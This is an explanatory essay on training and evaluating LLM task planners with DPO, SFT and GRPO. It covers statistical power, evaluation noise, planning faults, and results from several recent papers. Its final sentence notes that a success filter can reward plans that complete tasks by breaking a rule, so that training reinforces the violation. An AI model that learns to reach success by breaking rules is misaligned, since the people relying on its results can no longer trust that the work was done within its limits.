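The expected gain from a small training set is small, so the test has to be large enough to detect it. With the Llama executor, MPO's planner succeeded on 70 of 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks and the RFT planner on 64, a difference of 4.4 points.

For one planner with a success rate near 50% on 134 tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error, is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 134}$, or 4.3 points. For the difference between two planners tested on separate sets of 134 tasks, it is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 6.1 points. The measured success rates of two equally good planners would therefore differ by 4.4 points or more almost half the time.

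By the usual standard, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which here means 12 points. A planner that was truly 4.4 points better would reach that threshold only about 11% of the time. To raise that chance to 80%, the usual target for statistical power, the developer would need about 2,000 tasks per planner. With a test this small, any significant gain would also be at least 2.7 times the true gain, because it would have to be at least 12 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to calculate the power of a test before they run it.

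### The same tasks and repeated runs

Testing both planners on the same tasks helps because tasks that both solve or both fail drop out of the comparison. McNemar's test, the standard one for paired passes and failures, uses only the tasks that one planner solved and the other didn't. A lead of six tasks can therefore be strong or weak evidence:

| Tasks solved by only one planner | Split | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the planners are equal |
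|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 3% |
| 10 | 8 to 2 | 11% |
| 34 | 20 to 14 | 39% |

Xiong and colleagues tested their planners on the same 134 tasks, but we can't tell from the two averages which row applies. The last row is probably the most realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as the standard error for one model alone. Here that is 4.3 points, instead of 6.1 for an unpaired difference, and it corresponds to the two planners getting different results on about 34 tasks.

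Repeated runs reduce the error further. Wang divides it into prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging $K$ runs per task divides the variance from prediction noise by $K$ but leaves data noise unchanged. On one math benchmark, data noise was typically less than half as large as prediction noise. With exactly half, the numbers for 134 tasks would be:

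| Runs per task and planner | Standard error of the difference | Gain that the test detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 points | 12.1 points |
| 5 | 2.6 points | 7.3 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Unlimited | 1.9 points | 5.4 points |

Under these assumptions, no number of runs on 134 tasks would be enough to reliably detect a gain of 4.4 points, but five runs on each of about 370 tasks would be.

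A single run isn't reliable even at temperature 0, the setting Xiong and colleagues used for their tests. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 tasks. At temperature 0, scores from repeated runs of the same setup had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 points in the settings it discusses. In one case, two runs had the same first 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and failed, while the other continued "Let me check" and succeeded. For *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged web agent three times on 180 GitLab tasks. Its best and worst scores were 4.4 points apart, the same as MPO's lead over RFT.

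Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point gain about 36. These figures cover only prediction noise, so nine runs could establish that one agent is better on those 500 tasks, but not that it would be better on 500 others.

### A sound evaluation

The test tasks should be of different types than the training tasks. ALFWorld's unfamiliar tasks take place in new rooms but belong to the same six types as the training tasks, so a planner could do well on them by memorizing six plans. To find out whether it has learned anything more general, a developer could exclude every heating task from both SFT and DPO, then test on those.

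Families also affect the error bars. If DPO helps with one heating task, it probably helps with others, so 134 tasks from six families contain less information than 134 unrelated ones. By the formula for clustered data, a correlation of just 0.05 within families would raise the paired standard error from 4.3 points to 6.2, which cancels the benefit of pairing. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) therefore resamples whole families to calculate confidence intervals. It also points out that repeatedly splitting the same pool of families doesn't add evidence about new ones. Even this method gives a rough interval with only six families, so 40 families with five tasks each would be better than five families with 40 tasks each.

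The comparison needs at least three planners: the SFT planner, the same planner after DPO, and the same planner after further SFT on the chosen plans. Comparing the last two shows what the rejected plans add. DPO and the further SFT should have the same number of updates and equally thorough learning-rate searches.

Each method also needs several training seeds. In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026), ordinary DPO scored 0.494 on one instruction-following measure, with a standard deviation of 0.029 across five seeds, so the scores of two training runs that differ only in seed would typically be about 0.04 apart. Running one trained planner many times can't measure this variation, because every run uses the same weights.

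The executor, its prompt, its temperature and its step limit should stay the same throughout. If the executor is a commercial model, the developer should use a fixed version and alternate runs between the planners, so that any change in the service affects all of them equally.

Finally, the developer should choose $\beta$, the learning rate and the checkpoint on separate development tasks, because choosing them on the test tasks makes noise look like improvement. With the noise assumed in the table above, the best of 16 equally good planners, each run once on the same 134 tasks, would beat their average by nearly 5 points.

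Testing three planners with three seeds each, on 134 tasks with five runs per task, takes 6,030 runs. That is about 5% of the 120,000 runs that MPO needed to label its plans.

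## Which planning faults the training corrects

A few hundred or a few thousand preference pairs probably can't turn a poor planner into a good one. DPO mostly shifts probability among plans the model can already write, each pair gives information only about how its two plans differ, and a small set of pairs covers few situations. None of these three claims is entirely true, but together they give a good idea of which faults DPO can correct.

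### Plans the model can already write

The ideal planner in the DPO derivation reweights the reference model's plans, so any plan with zero probability under the reference model would stay at zero. But a language model hardly ever gives a text a probability of exactly zero, and the reweighting can make a rare plan much more common. Suppose the reference model's usual plans for a task always fail, but once in a million attempts it writes a plan that always works. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal planner would write the working plan about 2% of the time.

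In practice, sampling limits which faults the training can correct more than the loss does. If the planner writes the working plan once in 10,000 attempts and the developer samples five plans per task, the plan appears in about one task out of 2,000. The training doesn't directly raise the probability of a plan that never appears in a pair.

SuperIgor, presented in *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026), plays a simplified version of Minecraft. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model writes several plans for each instruction, and a separate executor, trained by RL, tries to carry them out. DPO then trains the planner to favor the plans that the executor completes more often. After the first cycle, the planner writes no new plans for the training instructions, so DPO can only change how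 the existing ones rank. The planner ranks them by probability, and the system keeps only those at the top. For an instruction to forge a stone pickaxe and mine coal, a plan that succeeded in 86% of runs rose to the top over two rounds of DPO, while plans that succeeded in about 68% stayed at the bottom.

Reinforcement learning (RL), which also trains a model on its own outputs, runs into similar trouble. In *Plan Before Search*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to train models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to break a question into ordered sub-questions before searching. Direct RL failed with most of them. Some models' outputs varied too little for the training to find anything better, and some models became unstable. Others lacked the skill of condensing each search's results, which the plan depended on. One pass of SFT on good examples got every model past these problems.

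The chosen plan can come from a stronger model instead of the planner, because DPO can raise the probability of its tokens whoever wrote them. This gives the planner something new to learn, but SFT on the same plan would teach it more directly, because DPO can also reduce its loss on the pair by making the rejected plan less likely.

A stronger model isn't always a better source of training traces. Qian and colleagues used SFT to train three other models on 4,500 filtered traces from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to plan through two stages of RL. These models scored 1.4 points higher on average than the same models trained on 4,500 filtered traces from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The small model had been trained specifically to plan this way, which may matter more than size.

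Search introduces less that is new to the planner than a stronger model does, because the planner still writes every step, but it can find rare combinations of steps. Suppose a plan needs ten correct steps and the planner gets each one right half the time. It will write the whole plan correctly about once in 1,000 attempts. If the developer can check each step before going on to the next, it takes only about 20 attempts at single steps. Agent Q's tree search uses the same effect, but it needs far more attempts because it has to judge each step by the runs that follow.

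Repeated rounds of training can also lead a planner to write longer plans. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solve planning puzzles, then fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions. They repeated this to produce five new generations. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, the original model mostly found solutions of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35.

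### The difference between two plans

If both plans in a pair include a step to open a drawer that doesn't exist, the comparison doesn't train the planner to avoid that mistake. If the plans differ in several ways, the label doesn't show which difference mattered, and the planner may learn whichever one lowers the loss fastest.

But training on a pair can affect much more than that difference, because all of a model's outputs depend on the same weights. The developer has little control over these other effects. Likelihood displacement is one example, and the rise in wrong answers from Khaki and colleagues' larger image-search agent may be another.

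An SFT term trains the planner to imitate the whole chosen plan, including the parts it shares with the rejected one. A developer could do this without any rejected plans.

### Lessons that carry over

A thousand pairs can't cover every tool, room and customer a planner may encounter, but broad coverage isn't necessary for lessons that apply almost everywhere, such as finishing the task before stopping. Other lessons are specific to one game, such as its requirement for numbered names.

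Some evidence suggests that lessons about planning carry over to new domains. In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to manage the repair of faulty PDDL files. At each step, their system, HALO, picks one of 21 repair agents to run next. They reworded and varied about 200 successful runs to get 12,000 to 15,000 single decisions for training. When they left four of the 11 planning domains out of training, the success rate on those four stayed within about 5 to 8 percentage points of the rate on familiar domains. It fell most where the vocabulary was least familiar. However, HALO uses SFT rather than DPO, and picking from a fixed list is easier to transfer than writing a plan.

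Volovikova and colleagues tested SuperIgor on instructions that combined familiar goals in new ways. With the same amount of executor training in each case, the results were:

| Planner | Training instructions | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 30% | 11% |
| No DPO, but the worst plans removed | 34% | 10% |
| DPO | 36% | 17% |

Removing bad plans helped only on the training instructions, while DPO also helped on new combinations. Every goal in the test had appeared in training, so this doesn't show that the planner would work on new goals.

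### Nine faults in the household task

DPO should therefore work best on a fault that the planner makes often, sometimes avoids, and makes in many kinds of tasks. These invented examples show nine common faults in the task of looking at the CD under the desk lamp:

| Fault | Example | Where a better plan could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | The plan ends with "take the CD". | The planner's own complete plans |
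| Redundant steps | The plan visits shelf 1 twice. | The planner's shorter successful plans |
| Wrong level of detail | The whole plan is "look at the CD under the lamp". | The planner's plans of other lengths |
| Invented objects | The plan opens a cabinet in a room without one. | Plans checked against a list of objects |
| Wrong tool | The plan heats the CD. | The planner's other plans, or examples |
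| Bad format | The steps run together, so the software can't separate them. | Correctly formatted examples |
| Missing domain knowledge | The planner doesn't know that the agent must hold the CD. | A lucky guess, a manual or a stronger model |
| Weak look-ahead | The agent picks up a bowl first and has no free hand for the CD. | Search, or many samples |
| Weak executor | The plan is right, but the executor skips "take the CD". | Nowhere, because the plan is already good |

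### Stopping early

The largest measured improvement is in task completion. For *FinTrace*, Cao and colleagues started with 10,912 financial questions that language models had worked on with data tools, and cleaning left 8,196 traces with at least one successful tool call. Each question came with a list of 30 tools, which included the ones used in the trace, others with similar descriptions and some picked at random.

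Cao and colleagues used part of the traces for SFT on two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. For each remaining question, each SFT model produced its own trace, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared it with the stored one. If Claude preferred the stored trace, it became the chosen output and the model's own trace became the rejected one. They dropped ties and cases where the model's own trace won. The whole dataset has a size of 8,196, but they don't report how many pairs were left.

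In each pair, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the chosen trace and a much smaller Qwen model wrote the rejected one, so part of what the planner learned from DPO may have been style.

In the results below, the tool score is an F1 score, which is high only if the model calls most of the tools in a reference trace and few others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the two scores for the final answer.

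| Model | Runs without an answer | Tool score (0–1) | Correctness (1–5) | Answer quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B after SFT | 10.2% | 0.58 | 2.75 | 2.52 |
| 8B after DPO | 16.3% | 0.56 | 2.46 | 2.35 |
| 32B after SFT | 43.9% | 0.60 | 2.05 | 1.93 |
| 32B after DPO | 5.8% | 0.64 | 2.96 | 2.71 |

DPO made the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, slightly worse on every measure in the table and the larger one much better. Cao and colleagues suggest that the smaller model picks tools less accurately and so needs more calls, which fill its context before it can answer. DPO made this worse by encouraging more calls.

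DPO corrected the larger model's tendency to end runs without an answer, which SFT had made worse. The share of such runs was 32.1% before any training and 43.9% after SFT. Test runs had a limit of seven turns and 28,000 tokens, so some of the runs without an answer may have hit a limit instead of stopping on their own.

Finishing more runs accounts for most of the gain in answer quality. A missing answer gets a quality score of 1. If we take those runs out, the answers that the larger model did finish averaged about 2.7 after SFT and 2.8 after DPO. By this estimate, about four-fifths of the rise from 1.93 to 2.71 came from having more answers, not better ones. The smaller model's finished answers also averaged about 2.7 after SFT and 2.6 after DPO. (These are rough figures, since a model may finish mainly the easier questions.)

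It's less clear that the rejected traces fixed the fault. The chosen traces came from questions outside the SFT set and were mostly examples of how to reach an answer. Further SFT on them might have had the same effect, but Cao and colleagues didn't test this. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also selected the pairs and scored the results. A second judge largely agreed with its ranking of 13 other models, but that check didn't include the trained Qwen models. The count of unfinished runs is the most reliable result because it doesn't depend on Claude's judgments.

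### Redundant steps and wrong tools

Cao and colleagues' results don't show that DPO suppresses redundant tool calls, although the team expected it to. In the 8-billion-parameter model, exact duplicates rose from about 4% of tool calls before training to 8% to 10% after it. This is partly because the untrained model made only about two calls per question, which left little room for repetition.

Success labels don't discourage redundant steps unless the run hits a limit. A plan that visits shelf 1 twice and still succeeds gets the same label as one that visits it once. Correcting this requires pairs in which both plans succeed and the rejected one is longer, or pairs that reject a particular wasted step. Chen and colleagues did shorten the average search by about 30% by training on pairs of successful and abandoned tool calls.

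In *FinTrace*, nearly all the improvement in tool choice came from SFT, which raised the tool score from 0.22 to 0.58 in the smaller model and from 0.33 to 0.60 in the larger one. DPO then lowered the smaller model's score by 0.02 and raised the larger model's by 0.04.

### The wrong level of detail

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama planner to match the detail of its plans to the task. Their system, AdaPlan-H, uses plans with up to three levels. The top level is a short outline of the whole task, and each further level restates the plan in smaller steps. For each training task, GPT-4o wrote five three-level plans based on a successful trace. The executor tried each plan with its top level alone, with two levels and with all three. The version with the highest average reward became the SFT example, and ties went to the version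 with fewer levels.

For DPO, Tan and colleagues built two kinds of pairs. In a level pair, the chosen plan has the best number of levels for the task and the rejected plan has a different number. The two plans have to come from different GPT-4o drafts because, within one draft, the one-level plan is the opening of the two-level plan, and a shared opening cancels out of the DPO loss. In a quality pair, the SFT planner writes both plans with the same number of levels, and the one with the higher average reward is chosen. Because level pairs differ in length, they added an SFT term to keep the planner from learning to write longer plans.

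They tested each part on familiar tasks with a Llama executor:

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT first | 25.5 | 48.3 |
| SFT only | 48.8 | 51.0 |
| SFT, then level pairs | 46.1 | 55.3 |
| SFT, then quality pairs | 48.6 | 47.6 |
| SFT, then both | 54.3 | 58.8 |

Training on one kind of pair alone beat SFT in only one of four cases, level pairs in ScienceWorld, so it isn't obvious why the two kinds together would add 5.5 and 7.7 points. The combined set is larger, and chance may have contributed, since 5.5 points is only about eight of ALFWorld's 140 familiar tasks. The SFT term may also explain some of the gain. The comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't include further SFT on the same chosen plans.

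Skipping the initial SFT hurt performance on ALFWorld and in SuperIgor. Without SFT, SuperIgor's success rate on single-goal instructions fell from 25% to 13% between the first and second cycles, whereas with SFT it rose from 35% to 45%.

AdaPlan-H, which adapts the level of detail in its plans, scored higher than MPO, which writes single-level plans, in 18 of 20 combinations of executor and test set. But a planner that always wrote three levels did slightly better than AdaPlan-H on ScienceWorld, scoring 62.6 on familiar tasks and 56.0 on unfamiliar ones, compared with 58.8 and 55.3. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, AdaPlan-H scored 59.0, the three-level planner 50.8 and a one-level planner 23.9. Too little detail can therefore lower scores sharply, but the evidence that too much detail hurts is mixed.

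### Bad format and invented objects

*FinTrace*, AdaPlan-H and SuperIgor don't measure how DPO affects formatting errors or invented objects. Imitation seems to be enough to correct much of the formatting. When Corrêa and colleagues fine-tuned their model on all its own Blocksworld solutions, both correct and incorrect, the number of tasks solved still rose from 52 to 79 out of 1,000. They suggest that the model became more familiar with PDDL syntax and better at following instructions.

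Software can also catch both faults while the agent is running. HALO has a repair agent for syntax errors, and a fixed rule calls it whenever the validator reports one. Another repair agent removes facts and actions that the model invented. In the household task, a program could compare the plan with the list of furniture and request a new plan if the cabinet isn't on the list.

Preference pairs could even make invented objects more common. If the training rooms usually have a cabinet, plans that include one will often succeed, and the planner may learn to include a cabinet in its plans for every room. A plan to search wherever the CD might be doesn't have this problem.

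### Missing knowledge and weak look-ahead

In SuperIgor's game, making a furnace requires stone, and collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe. A plan that leaves out one of these prerequisites will fail however the executor carries it out. Volovikova and colleagues addressed this before DPO by repeatedly prompting the language model for the subtasks each goal depends on and using the answers it gave consistently to write the plans. After the first cycle, the agent succeeded on 35% of single-goal instructions with this step and 6% without it.

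The language model already had that knowledge, and the questions elicited it. Other models had less of it or expressed it less clearly. Of the 23 subtasks that people had identified, the Qwen model missed two and Microsoft's Phi-4 missed eight. DPO can teach a missing fact only if at least one candidate plan is consistent with it. If every plan lacks the pickaxe, every plan fails and there is no pair to train on. A planner that includes "take the CD" in a few of its plans can learn from their success that the step matters, even without knowledge of the game's rule. If it never includes the step, the developer has to add the rule to the prompt or use SFT on plans from another source.

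Look-ahead means foreseeing how an early step affects later ones. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked places, a box pushed into a corner can never come out. After five rounds of SFT, Corrêa and colleagues' model solved almost three times as many Sokoban tasks and found longer solutions than before. Better look-ahead could explain this, but so could fewer careless errors. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 35-step solution 2.5% of the time. At 95%, it completes one 17% of the time without looking any further ahead. Corrêa and colleagues didn't compare their method with DPO, and none of the DPO experiments described above isolates look-ahead.

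### Weak executors

SuperIgor also shows how much an executor can limit the results of good plans. Volovikova and colleagues trained an executor on correct plans written by people, starting with easy plans and moving on to harder ones as it improved. It completed 56% to 65% of single-goal instructions, but only 43% of those that combined several goals. In a related test, an executor trained this way mastered 14 subtasks, while one trained on the same plans without the gradual progression mastered only five.

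DPO can adapt a planner to a weak executor by favoring plans that the executor can already complete. This raises success in the short run, but the training may reject correct plans that a better executor could carry out. Volovikova and colleagues note that when progress stalls, it is hard to tell whether the plans or the executor is at fault.

Tan and colleagues recommend labeling plans with the same executor that will later use them, but their results support this on only one of two benchmarks. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen executor, switching from Llama's labels to its own raised the score on familiar ScienceWorld tasks from 45.7 to 59.3, but lowered it on familiar ALFWorld tasks from 85.0 to 75.0. The results on unfamiliar tasks followed the same pattern.

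### DPO compared with GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of RL that also compares plans for the same task, but it doesn't need pairs. The planner writes a group of plans, and each plan $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets an advantage, usually

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If four plans succeed in 80%, 60%, 60% and 40% of runs, their advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and plans with a negative one less likely, and it limits the size of each update. The updated planner then writes new plans for the next round. GRPO therefore needs new outputs and rewards throughout training, while DPO can work from a stored log.

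Volovikova and colleagues tried both methods on SuperIgor's planner:

| Planner | Success rate | Instructions never solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.11 | 234 |
| After GRPO | 0.18 | 175 |
| After DPO | 0.21 | 166 |

Both methods helped, and DPO did slightly better, by three points. But the comparison has no error bars, and variation between training runs could easily account for a difference of that size.

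Volovikova and colleagues think DPO did better than GRPO because rewards vary in scale from one instruction to another, and DPO only has to rank the plans for each instruction. This explanation isn't convincing if they used the usual form of GRPO, which removes such differences by dividing by the standard deviation. A likelier reason is that SuperIgor mainly uses its planner to rank existing plans by probability. The DPO loss printed in the paper leaves out the reference model, so it directly trains the planner to give the better plan a higher probability. GRPO might do better with a planner that has to write new plans.

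### When successes are enough

Rejected plans aren't always necessary. Mangannavar and colleagues trained HALO with SFT alone, on runs in which GPT-5-mini had chosen the repair agents. They kept a run only if a validator accepted the final plan. HALO then solved more problems than GPT-5-mini in the same role:

| Problems | GPT-5-mini | HALO |
|---|---|---|
| PlanBench (classical planning) | 91.6% | 94.9% |
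| Natural Plan (meetings and trips) | 51.5% | 88.8% |
| Other classical puzzles | 93.0% | 95.8% |

A student can beat its teacher this way because it copies only the runs in which the teacher succeeded. But HALO also uses fixed rules for about a third of its decisions, and GPT-5-mini had no such rules. Mangannavar and colleagues call this filtering of runs essential, but their main results don't include a version trained on unfiltered runs. They also point out that imitation can't teach HALO a strategy that its teacher never used.

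Corrêa and colleagues tested a filter that kept only correct solutions and, if a task had several, only the shortest. After five rounds, the model solved 154 of the 1,000 Blocksworld tasks, about twice as many as the version trained without the filter. It also needed only 356 training traces, compared with 4,017 without the filter.

The test used the training tasks, so it doesn't show how well the model would handle new ones. But the model hadn't simply memorized the answers. Each of the 356 traces came from a different task, so in a typical test the model failed at least 200 tasks for which it had trained on a correct solution.

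Corrêa and colleagues also prove that SFT on a model's own correct solutions moves the weights in the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic RL method, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Failed solutions have no effect because their reward is zero. For a single task, the first DPO updates on pairs of the planner's own plans also move the weights in this direction on average. The failed plans only make these updates larger, and only slightly when the planner usually fails.

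SFT on verified successes is therefore a sensible first choice when the planner usually fails but sometimes succeeds, a reliable checker exists, and the developer can collect new runs after each round. Rejected plans are more useful when the planner usually succeeds but keeps making a particular mistake, or when the developer can't collect new runs and has few successes to imitate. They can also help in intermediate cases. For example, MPO's planner did somewhat better than one trained only on its best plans.

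The link to REINFORCE also means that a filter acts as a reward function, even if nobody designed it as one. If the filter accepts plans that complete the task by breaking a rule, SFT will reinforce the violation just as RL would.
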